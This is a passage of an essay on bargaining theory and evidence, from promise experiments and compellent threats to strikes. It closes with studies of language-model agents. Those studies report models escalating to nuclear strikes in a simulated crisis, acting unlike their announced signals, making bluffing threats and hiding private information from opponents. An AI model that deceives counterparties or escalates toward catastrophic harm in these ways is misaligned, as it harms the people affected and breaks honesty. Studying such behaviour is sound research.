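The promises were also useful to A. In the $7 version, an A who trusted every B who could write would have earned only about $4.90 on average, since 49% of them rolled. An A who trusted only those who promised would have earned an average of $8.30 from them, because 83% kept their word. Most As seem to have understood this, since 67% in that version went in after a promise and 28% without one.

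Other researchers worried that people kept their promises because the experimenters could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, which hid each person's choices from the experimenters as well. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Communication also increases cooperation in many other games. In a 2010 meta-analysis of experiments on social dilemmas, which resemble the prisoner's dilemma, Daniel Balliet found that the effect was large, and larger when people talked face to face than when they wrote.

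### Guilt or keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg suggested that people keep promises because they feel guilty when they disappoint somebody. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A gave to B's rolling. B then thinks A was expecting 10τ dollars. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, so B's guilt is proportional to 10τ. Let γ measure how sensitive B is to guilt. B compares:

- from not rolling, 14 − 10γτ
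- from rolling, 10

B does better by rolling if γτ is above 0.4. If B thinks A was 40% sure that B would roll, B rolls only if γ is above 1. If B's promise raises that figure to 80%, B rolls if γ is above 0.5. A promise can therefore give B a reason to keep it simply because B thinks A believes it, so the messages are not quite cheap talk.

To test this, the experimenters asked participants to guess each other's beliefs and paid them for accurate guesses. In every condition, Bs who rolled thought As had expected more of them. When B could write in the $5 version, for example, the average guess was 73% among Bs who rolled and 45% among those who didn't. But participants guessed after making their choices. Someone who had decided to roll might have assumed that A expected it, in which case the choice caused the belief.

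Another explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, separated this motive from guilt about disappointing people by giving some participants a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The person deciding knew about the switch and could see whether someone else had made the new partner a promise. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so their expectations stayed the same. If guilt were the only motive, the switch should have made no difference. But roughly three quarters of those who had made a promise acted kindly towards the person they had promised, while only a little over half did so towards a new partner to whom someone else had promised the same thing. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own promises.

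Ismayilov reached a similar conclusion with messages that sometimes failed to arrive. An undelivered message could not have raised A's expectations, yet 39% of Bs who had promised to roll did so, compared with 11% of those who had written something else. When the message arrived, the figures were 59% and 45%. As in the original experiment, people chose whether to promise, so part of each gap may reflect differences between those who promise and those who don't.

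A simple preference for keeping one's word does not explain everything either. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the handwritten notes with a bare promise that B could either send or not. People then behaved much as they did when they could not send messages, whereas the bare promise should have worked if giving one's word were enough. They took the results mainly as support for the guilt explanation, though they also found some evidence that people dislike lying.

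In a later experiment, researchers randomly varied how strongly promisors thought the other person was relying on them. This changed how the promisors behaved, which showed that the belief influenced the behaviour rather than the reverse. People seem to feel bound by their own promises, and more so when they know that somebody is counting on them.

### Imitating a stubborn opponent

In Abreu and Gul's theory of reputational bargaining, people hold out because the other side might take them for a committed type. The theory is difficult to test outside a laboratory, because nobody knows how many committed types real bargainers think there are. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, dealt with this by adding computer players that never retreated from a fixed demand. The two players in each pair first made their demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible,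 each player then kept choosing between insisting and giving in.

As the theory mainly predicted, people copied the demands of the computer players, though some did the opposite and asked only for what a stubborn opponent would leave them. However, people made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicted, and their disputes lasted longer. This may be because participants expected some of the other people to be stubborn too, so the experimenters controlled only part of what they believed.

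*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) examines this possibility and whether being able to leave the negotiation stops people from holding out. In the experiment, 392 students in Norway and Denmark played 2,180 bargaining games and earned 24 to 32 euros on average. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. If everybody were selfish and rational, and knew that everybody else was, the first proposer would ask for about 53% and the other player would accept at once.

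In some sessions, a quarter of a participant's opponents were computers that always demanded 70%, and everybody knew this. In some, either player could also walk away, which gave each of them a third of the sum. That is more than the 30% a computer would leave them, so by Compte and Jehiel's theory nobody should gain by imitating the computers.

The table gives the share of people whose first demand was for more than two thirds of the sum, leaving out the first three games to allow for learning:

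| | Nobody can walk away | Either player can walk away |
|---|---|---|
| **With computer players** | 45% | 13% |
| **Without computer players** | 11% | 10% |

People largely stopped imitating the computers when they could walk away. In sessions without computer players, there was little imitation even when people could not walk away. Those sessions probably included some stubborn people, but participants had no shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand. The theory assumes that bargainers agree about this, and few would outside a laboratory.

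Heggedal and colleagues estimated that 10% to 13% of participants were stubborn. These people kept demanding more than two thirds in later games, even when opponents routinely walked away. "Stubborn" may be too strong for some of them, because in the sessions without computer players or the option to walk away, only half of those who opened with such a demand made another one if the game reached a third round.

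The option to walk away reduced delay but did not increase the players' total earnings. Each time somebody used it, each player got a third and the remaining third was lost. Responders walked away immediately in 18% of the games between people when computers were also present, and in 16% when they were not. Most were reacting to greedy demands, but some gave up money they could have had by accepting. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this mainly to a dislike of unequal terms. A bargainer who will give up money to avoid an unfair deal is hard to exploit, but as with the random refusals discussed earlier, both sides lose when he walks away.

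### Larger stakes and other people

In the trust game, a B who kept a promise gave up $4, so it is hard to tell how many people would keep one that cost them a year's income. Higher stakes could make bargainers more or less firm, because they increase both the gain from standing firm and the loss if talks fail. Experimenters in Slovakia compared different stakes in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. People refused less often when the stakes were higher, and proposers learned to offer less. Large sums may therefore weaken the resistance to unfair terms that Heggedal and colleagues observed.

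Laboratory experiments also limit how much participants can lose. Participants receive a fee for turning up and normally go home with more money than they brought, so no experiment of this kind reproduces the −9 of a real crash. The students in the bargaining games had at most ten games to learn from, while professional negotiators have years. That much experience might teach negotiators to avoid pointless delay or to exploit it better.

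Most of these experiments also keep people anonymous, which removes some of the usual reasons to keep a promise. In a trust game similar to Charness and Dufwenberg's, people cooperated about 10% more when the other player would know for certain if they had behaved selfishly. Anonymity also makes it easier to back down. A student who gives in loses a few euros and nobody finds out, but a union leader or minister may have to explain the decision to people who can remove them from office.

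## Threats and signals in wars and strikes

People can lose their lives or livelihoods in wars and strikes, and no experimenter could create stakes like these. But governments and unions choose when to make a threat partly by judging how the other side will react, so researchers struggle to separate the effect of a threat from the circumstances that led to it.

### How often demands backed by force succeed

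Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, gathered cases in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. He applied these rules:

- The demand had to be explicit and call for a material change. China's warning in 1950 that American troops should not enter North Korea doesn't count, because they had not yet done so.
- The challenger had to promise future military action, either in words or by visibly moving its forces as it made the demand. Threats between states already at war don't count.
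- Both sides had to be states, so threats against rebels or terrorists don't count.

Unlike Schelling, Sechser did not think a compellent threat needed a deadline. He observed that leaders rarely set one explicitly because they prefer to keep their options open.

The target fully complied in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41.4%. Partial compliance counts as a failure, as do cases in which the challenger took by force what the target had refused to give. The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, even though the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

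Two earlier studies estimated that threats to defend another country succeeded about 59% and 50% of the time. This fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

The two kinds of threat can also be hard to tell apart. Americans saw their threats against China in the 1950s as deterring an attack on Taiwan, while China could see them as forcing it to accept the division of its territory. The supplier and the factory had the same difficulty over what counted as normal terms. Sechser classifies a threat by who physically held the disputed thing when it was made. If a state seizes an island and then warns the previous owner to stay away, he treats the warning as deterrence.

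He also compared success rates in different circumstances:

| Circumstance | Success rate when true | Success rate when false |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger mobilised or staged visible manoeuvres | 50.0% of 162 | 12.5% of 48 |
| Challenger was a democracy | 40.0% of 65 | 42.1% of 145 |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% of 163 | 59.6% of 47 |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 18.2% of 33 | 45.8% of 177 |

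The theory of costly signals would predict the large difference for mobilisation. But a government that cares more about a dispute is more likely both to mobilise and to fight, so the target may have been responding to what it already knew about how much the government cared. Mobilising also improves the challenger's chance of winning, as Slantchev pointed out, which alone could persuade a target to give in.

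Threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other governments, although democratic leaders should find it easier to commit themselves publicly. Even more surprisingly, richer and better-armed challengers succeeded less often than poorer and weaker ones.

### Disputes that never reach a threat

One explanation for the poor record of strong challengers is that their easiest victories are missing from the data. Imagine 100 disputes in which the challenger is much stronger than the target, and 100 in which they are evenly matched:

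| | Much stronger challenger | Evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives way before any threat** | 80 | 20 |
| **Challenger makes a threat** | 20 | 80 |
| **Target gives way to the threat** | 5 | 40 |
| **Success rate of recorded threats** | 25% | 50% |
| **Challenger gets its way overall** | 85% | 60% |

Strong challengers have the worse record in this example, even though strength helps them, because most weak targets gave in early and those that held out were unusually determined. Fearon had made this kind of argument about deterrence. If an ally's promise of protection is clear from the start, only an attacker willing to fight the ally will challenge that promise, so strong alliances can appear to fail more often.

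Selection can also raise the success rate of the threats that are made, because a government that expects defiance may never make its demand. A government therefore can't infer from the 41.4% figure how likely its next threat is to work.

Sechser offers a different explanation, which does not depend on missing cases. A target may fear that giving in will bring more demands, and a powerful challenger may find it harder to promise convincingly that it won't make them.

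The problem is worse for deterrence, since successful deterrence looks the same as peace between states that never meant to fight. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that a well-known collection of deterrence cases counted as successes some cases in which it was unclear that anyone had planned an attack. Sechser thinks this is less of a problem for compellence data, because a target is seldom already about to give up what the challenger demands.

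### Do nuclear weapons help?

A nuclear threat is an extreme case of a threat that would also hurt the threatener if carried out. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, analysed more than 200 compellent threats and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others, even after they tried to correct for selection. They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory and that using them as punishment would also harm the challenger. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, they add that a challenger's survival is rarely at stake when it tries to coerce another state, so the target has little reason to believe it would use nuclear weapons. The same challenger might be believed if it were defending itself.

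Only six threats by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones succeeded in Sechser's data, and he thought only one of these plausibly invoked nuclear weapons. This was the Soviet threat against France in 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt to retake the Suez Canal. It is doubtful that this threat made France stop. According to *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), the British stopped because the United States threatened to cut off their access to dollars during a currency crisis, and the French prime minister wanted to continue but could not do so alone.

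In the same journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann's article, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig reported that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents tended to win crises. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he defended this result as robust and noted that the two studies measured different causes and different outcomes. Kroenig used a long-established dataset of international crises, and Sechser could match only 27% of those crises to a compellent threat in his own dataset. A state that keeps what it already has can win a crisis without compelling anyone to do anything, so nuclear weapons could help states defend the status quo but be of little use for changing it.

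In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that both sides of this debate have neglected selection. When a state can see a crisis coming, it can stay out if it expects to lose. The states that remain are well matched in strength and determination, so their arsenals no longer predict who will win, and the outcome depends on how they signal during the crisis. A target taken by surprise has no such choice, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. They examined every case of nuclear compellence since 1945, including the American demand for Japan's surrender that year. In an earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they counted 30% of such attempts as successes and judged that these generally fitted their theory. But nuclear threats are so rare that a few disputed cases could change these findings.

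### Do voters punish empty threats?

Audience costs, the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down from a public threat, are even harder to observe. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, looked for them with experiments inside opinion surveys. He randomly assigned participants to different versions of an imaginary crisis. In some, the president stayed out, and in others he made a threat and then failed to carry it out. Because the assignment was random, any difference in approval must come from the difference between the versions.

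People disapproved more of the president who backed down, especially if he had escalated further beforehand. Many mentioned his inconsistency or the damage to the country's credibility. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) repeated an audience-cost experiment and three others in seven democracies, including India, Nigeria and Brazil, and found that the results generalised well beyond the United States.

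Snyder and Borghard looked for the same penalty in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. They focused mainly on four crises that seemed favourable to the theory. Suez was the clearest test, because Britain and France issued an ultimatum with a twelve-hour deadline, sent in a small force when Egypt refused, and then withdrew.

The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, suffered little for this. In September 1956, before the ultimatum, 49% of the British public opposed threatening Egypt with troops and 34% supported it. Just after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. The French prime minister's approval rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March. Eden's critics mostly attacked him for using force at all, or for misleading Parliament,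 and seldom for failing to finish what he had started.

These polls don't prove that the broken ultimatum did Eden no harm, since he might have been even more popular if he had never made it. Jimmy Carter's case is harder to interpret. He threatened Iran with force in April 1980 over its American hostages, did not follow through after a failed rescue, and lost the presidency that year. But 58% of Americans had already wanted stronger action in January. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished a policy they thought weak, and would have done so even if Carter had made no threat.

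The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers that ended without war. He therefore left out any crisis in which leaders on both sides tied their hands and then had to fight. Slantchev also objected that the theory itself does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. If he is right, the fact that democracies did no better in Sechser's data is evidence against an added assumption about democracy rather than against the mechanism.

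### How the surveys and the histories can both be right

The penalty for backing down can be real but rare, because leaders take care not to incur it. In the crises that Snyder and Borghard reviewed, leaders preferred vague warnings of "grave consequences" to threats that left them no way out. A vague warning let them say later that the opponent's action was not the kind they had meant, or that circumstances had changed. In another survey experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty was much smaller when a president said he had backed down because of new information. Tomz's participants read about a clear threat and a clear retreat, but real governments work hard to avoid presenting voters with either.

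Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, argue that if the penalty for backing down were large, leaders would foresee it and never back down, so nobody would see it imposed. They therefore inferred the penalty's size for each country from a model of how disputes begin and end. In that model, a country facing a larger penalty starts more disputes, because it can commit itself more firmly, but larger penalties everywhere would make the world more peaceful by discouraging opponents from starting disputes of their own. These conclusions depend on the model being right, since the penalty itself remains unobserved. Snyder and Borghard think defenders of audience costs go too far in arguing that the penalty would never be seen, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, as at Suez, and historians can see what happens next.

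A survey could correctly detect a penalty for backing down that is too small to change what a leader does. Trager makes this criticism of Tomz in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, because Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the political penalty for going to war.

The other side must also know about the penalty. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country that wanted the United States to close a military base. When its leader made a threat and backed down, the share who thought his own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when he had made no threat. A threat also led more participants to expect an attack. Both effects were about the same size for a dictator as for an elected leader, which agrees with Sechser's finding that democracies have no advantage.

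But asking members of the public about a foreign leader's popularity draws their attention to it. Snyder and Borghard found no evidence that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, considered what Eden would lose by backing down. According to one of his advisers, Nasser watched films of a huge anti-war rally in London and cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. British public opinion did affect Nasser, but it made Eden's threat less credible.

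### Why strikes test theories of private information

Studies of strikes avoid part of the selection problem. A labour contract expires on a known date, so researchers can collect data on all the negotiations at a group of firms, including those that ended without a strike. They can also measure how long each strike lasted and what wage the two sides agreed on.

With strikes, as with Fearon's wars, the question is why the two sides don't agree at the start on the terms they eventually settle for. One answer is that the firm knows its profits better than the union does, and a struggling firm can endure a strike to prove that it cannot pay higher wages.

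Suppose a contract covers 300 working days. Before wages, the firm earns $200 a day from each worker if it is prosperous and $100 if it is struggling. The union offers to settle for $120 a day now or for $100 after a strike of 60 days. The prosperous firm makes:

- by settling now, 300 × (200 − 120) = $24,000 per worker
- by waiting, 240 × (200 − 100) = $24,000 per worker

If the union asks for slightly less than $120, the prosperous firm settles at once. The struggling firm would lose money at that wage, so it takes the strike. If workers earn nothing while on strike, the union does better with this pair of offers than by asking for $100 immediately, as long as it thinks the firm is more likely to be prosperous than not.

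But the union has to be able to keep the strike going. Once the firm refuses $120, the union knows the firm is struggling, and the union would gain by accepting $100 the next day. A prosperous firm that expected this would also refuse $120.

Models of this kind predict that longer strikes end in lower wages. Reputational bargaining theory predicts no relationship between a strike's length and the wage if each side concedes at a constant rate, as in Abreu and Gul's model. The firm is then as likely to be the one that gives in when the strike ends after a week as when it ends after three months.

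In 1989 the economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson compared several such models with the evidence on strikes. They saw bargaining largely as a way for each side to communicate what it privately knew. Research on wages has not settled which model is best. Sheena McConnell found that wages in American contracts were lower after longer strikes, by about 3% for a strike of 100 days. In 1990 David Card found no clear relationship of this kind in Canadian manufacturing. His result fits the model of mutual stubbornness better, but it does not rule out private information about profits, because firms also differ in ways that affect both wages and strikes.

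Other evidence gives some support to the private-information explanation of strikes. Joseph Tracy found that strikes were more common at firms whose share prices were more volatile, which suggests that their profits were harder to predict. Strikes also tend to be shorter when business is good, as one would expect if delay then costs the firm more. But they are also more frequent then, which the simple model does not explain.

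Part of the answer may be that unions have a milder threat than striking, which is to keep working under the expired contract while talks continue. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy examined about 5,000 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989. Workers went on strike in roughly a tenth of them and kept working under the expired contract in nearly half. Staying at work is less attractive when inflation has eroded the old wage or when other jobs are plentiful, so unions strike more often then.

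### What observation and experiment each reveal

The histories show how leaders behave when they can choose their own words, which Tomz's surveys could not. Real leaders usually avoid making clear threats, but an experimenter who writes one into the story has already made that choice for them. Strike records likewise show that many unions keep working without a contract, an option that the designer of a simple bargaining experiment might not think to include.

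Experimenters can change the threat and keep everything else the same, whereas nobody can rerun Suez with a united British public to see whether Nasser would have given way. They can also control what bargainers know, as when they told participants that a quarter of their opponents were computers programmed to be stubborn. Card could observe the wage and the length of each strike, but not what the union believed about the firm's profits when it walked out.

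## Experiments with AI agents that bargain and threaten

Researchers can run the same imaginary crisis many times, unlike a real one such as Suez, by having language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play the leaders. They can also have each model write down its reasons before it moves. In the experiments described here, the agents could threaten, promise and mislead each other, but they had no way to bind themselves to a threat or promise.

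### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead two imaginary nuclear powers in a dispute over territory: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides took these steps without seeing what the other was doing:

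- They assessed the situation and judged how far they could trust the opponent's statements.
- They predicted the opponent's next action.
- They issued a public signal, which stated what they intended to do now and how they would respond to further moves.
- They chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Eight concessions scored below 0, and diplomatic and conventional military pressure scored from 3 to 100. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The model that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead ended the game.

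No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side de-escalate. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings as well as attacks. For actions at or above the level of a limited strike, Payne reports 18% in his main text but 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix table. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them.

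These rates don't show whether the threats had any effect, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. They also aren't comparable with the 41.4% of demands that Sechser's targets met in full, since a state can de-escalate without meeting its opponent's demand. The 268 actions came from only 21 games, and moves within a game influence each other, so these actions provide much less evidence than 268 separate crises would.

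The scoring discouraged concessions. If both sides chose the same action, neither gained territory, whether they were exchanging protests or bombarding each other. A side that conceded alone lost territory, and the two sides had no way to sign a settlement. Heavy fighting wore down both armies, but the outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Payne says territory stands for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. His game was therefore much closer to pure conflict than Chicken is, and the models' refusal to concede may not carry over to disputes in which both sides can gain from an agreement.

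### Signals that arrived too late

The models often did something other than what they had announced. GPT-5.2 matched its signals on 75% of turns, Claude on 72% and Gemini on 50%. Claude's record varied with how aggressively it acted:

| Score of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Did less than announced | Did more than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 200** | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| **200 to 500** | 27% | 3% | 70% |
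| **Above 500** | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy in which Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it when they rose. Part of the pattern may come from how he measured it, because he seems to have grouped the turns by Claude's actions rather than by its signals. Even if a player's actions differed from its signals at random, many of its most aggressive actions would still go further than it had signalled.

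He also counted an action as a match if its score was within 50 points of the signal. A player could announce artillery exchanges (60), launch an all-out conventional war (100) and still count as honest, whereas most single steps between nuclear options would count as deception. Claude did more than it had announced on 17.8% of turns and less on 10.5%. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced.

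According to Payne's detailed description of the procedure, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A statement about the current turn therefore couldn't influence the opponent's choice on that turn, though it could affect the sender's reputation later. Threats about future turns could still have worked. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit threats and often failed to act on them, and Claude described it as a bluffer in its written reasoning. Yet opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, so this reputation made little visible difference to their responses on the next turn.

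### Deadlines, briefings and accidents

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave like two different players. In three scenarios, the models knew only that the game would last at most 40 turns. The other four had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, they won as follows:

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
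|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most aggressive action in each game had a median score of 175, the level at which a state moves nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900. Payne suggests that its training, in which people rate a model's answers, made restraint its default but not an absolute rule, so GPT-5.2 abandoned restraint when a deadline meant that restraint would lose the game. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation.

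But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the leaders were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that defeat could mean their execution and that they had to consider all options. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story. He mentions, without giving figures, that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when he did not enforce the deadline, which supports his explanation.

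The deadlines also protected anyone who attacked at the last moment. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and final turn. It reasoned that a nuclear strike might bring retaliation but that the alternative was certain defeat. It struck and won, and the game ended before its opponent could retaliate. A real government would still have had to deal with the consequences. This protection can't explain all the results, because half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early.

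GPT-5.2 carried out two all-out nuclear attacks, both by accident. Payne had added a rule to represent accidents and unauthorised launches. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several limited strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Claude never went beyond threatening cities.

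In one of its two attacks, GPT-5.2 announced several limited nuclear strikes and chose that action on the same turn, so its signal was honest. Payne nonetheless presents this attack as an example of a player exploiting its reputation for restraint.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the other side that an escalation was accidental, but none did. Such a message would have been cheap talk, since a player that escalated on purpose would have the same reason to send it. Without an explanation, however, opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

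The prompts also told the models to play either a cautious president who worried about appearing weak or a premier described as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. When Gemini wrote as the premier, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how readily any of them would escalate under a neutral briefing.

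Payne also argues that credible players can make a crisis worse. In a single game, two copies of Claude that mostly rated each other as credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, but they played all 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two games used different scenarios, so we can't conclude much about credibility from their speed or outcome.

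No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. He cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' behaviour.

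### Bargaining over a supply contract

Payne's players had little to agree on, but Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had a buyer and a seller negotiate a deal from which both could profit. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely.

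The prompts included all of this, along with how much each side's payoff would shrink with each round of delay, but no instructions on how to bargain. Liang and Xu could therefore compare the results with a calculated equilibrium.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first bargained with copies of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and secured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit. But they took almost three rounds on average, rather than the equilibrium's 1.25. After accounting for the profit lost to delay, they kept about 66% of the available profit, compared with about 96% in equilibrium.

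Some agents agreed to contracts that lost money for their own side, although the prompts told them not to. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, 0.6% of negotiations between models in the middle group, and none between the most capable. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, accounted for most of these contracts. Usually the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from its sales.

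In theory, the more patient side should get much more of the profit. When the buyer lost 60% of its payoff with each round of delay and the seller lost only 10%, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but the models gave it 40%. With these rates reversed, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 91%, but the models gave it 71%. Patience helped, but all nine models stayed closer to an equal split than the theory predicts.

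### Hiding good news from the seller

A buyer who expects to sell 80 units may want to pretend that it expects to sell only 40, so that the seller thinks there is less profit to share. The two sides can make about $2,160 together if demand is high and $960 if it is low. Suppose the seller always leaves the buyer the same share of the profit it believes is available. A buyer with high demand then expects:

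- with a 13% share, about $280 by telling the truth and $360 by buying 40 units as if demand were low
- with a 40% share, about $860 by telling the truth and $620 by pretending

A buyer who pretends gives up half of the sales, so pretending benefits the buyer only if their share is below about 20%. An impatient buyer, whose equilibrium share is 13%, therefore has the most reason to pretend.

Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each turn. Buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand on about 14% of turns on average, compared with about 1% for buyers whose demand really was low. Buyers with low demand tried to make their situation clear more often (65% against 22%). The models therefore seemed to distinguish buyers with a reason to hide their demand from those without one. But impatient buyers, who should have pretended most often, did so least often.

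Liang and Xu treat this as a departure from the theory. It does depart from the equilibrium, but it may have been a reasonable response to the opponents these buyers actually faced. Impatient buyers received about 40% of the profit on average, and at that share a buyer with high demand does better by telling the truth.

When Liang and Xu repeated the experiment but let agents exchange only numerical offers, agreement fell only to 96.4% and the share of possible profit to 92.8%. The agents could evidently learn most of what they needed to know from the offers. Messages still affected the terms for some models. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 42% of the profit when it could send and receive messages and 51% when it couldn't.

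### Which model gets the better terms

When two models from the same company bargained with each other, the more capable one got better terms. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 got 52% of the profit, compared with 35% for the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 also held out longer as the seller, taking 2.46 rounds on average compared with 2.03 for GPT-5-mini.

Capability was a poor guide when models from different companies met. Liang and Xu paired each company's most capable model with the other two in both roles, in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. On average, the models obtained these shares of the profit:

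| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 67% | 48% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 55% | 43% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | about 60% | 27% |

When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained with each other, the buyer got 91% of the profit. Results against other models show that this was mainly because Qwen3-Max was a soft seller. Gemini split the profit almost equally with its own copy and did best against the other models. Its first offers typically claimed more than 80% for itself. When both copies open this way, neither may gain an advantage, while an opponent that opens more modestly may concede more.

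Principals can also influence the terms by misstating in the prompt how much the agent loses from delay. When a seller lost 30% of its payoff with each round of delay, seven of the nine models earned more for it if the prompt said 10%, which made the agent act more patiently. When a buyer lost 10% a round, five models did better on average if the prompt exaggerated the loss, perhaps because they settled sooner.

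In these experiments, both agents took the figures in the prompt as fact. A real opponent would have as little reason to believe a principal's claim that it is patient as to believe its account of a contract nobody else can see.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Liang and Xu's agents bargained mainly over one sum of money. When a negotiation covers several issues, each side can give up things it cares little about in return for things it values, provided it knows what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make such trades. The agents negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including the price, model, interior, warranty and delivery date. Each agent had private preferences, which the researchers varied at random.

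In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B played both roles, 100 times under each condition. The payoffs below run from 0, the worst deal an agent could accept, to 1, its ideal deal:

| Who knows the other's preferences | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
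| **Buyer** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less certain, at less than twice its standard error. The seller should have gained from the information, but there is no sign in the results that it did.

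The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the information. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers had correctly identified more than 70% of the preferences that the researchers checked for. But sellers used what they knew to please the buyer. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior could offer it in return for a higher price. Yet when sellers gave up the interior or model they preferred, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when buyers made the concession instead.

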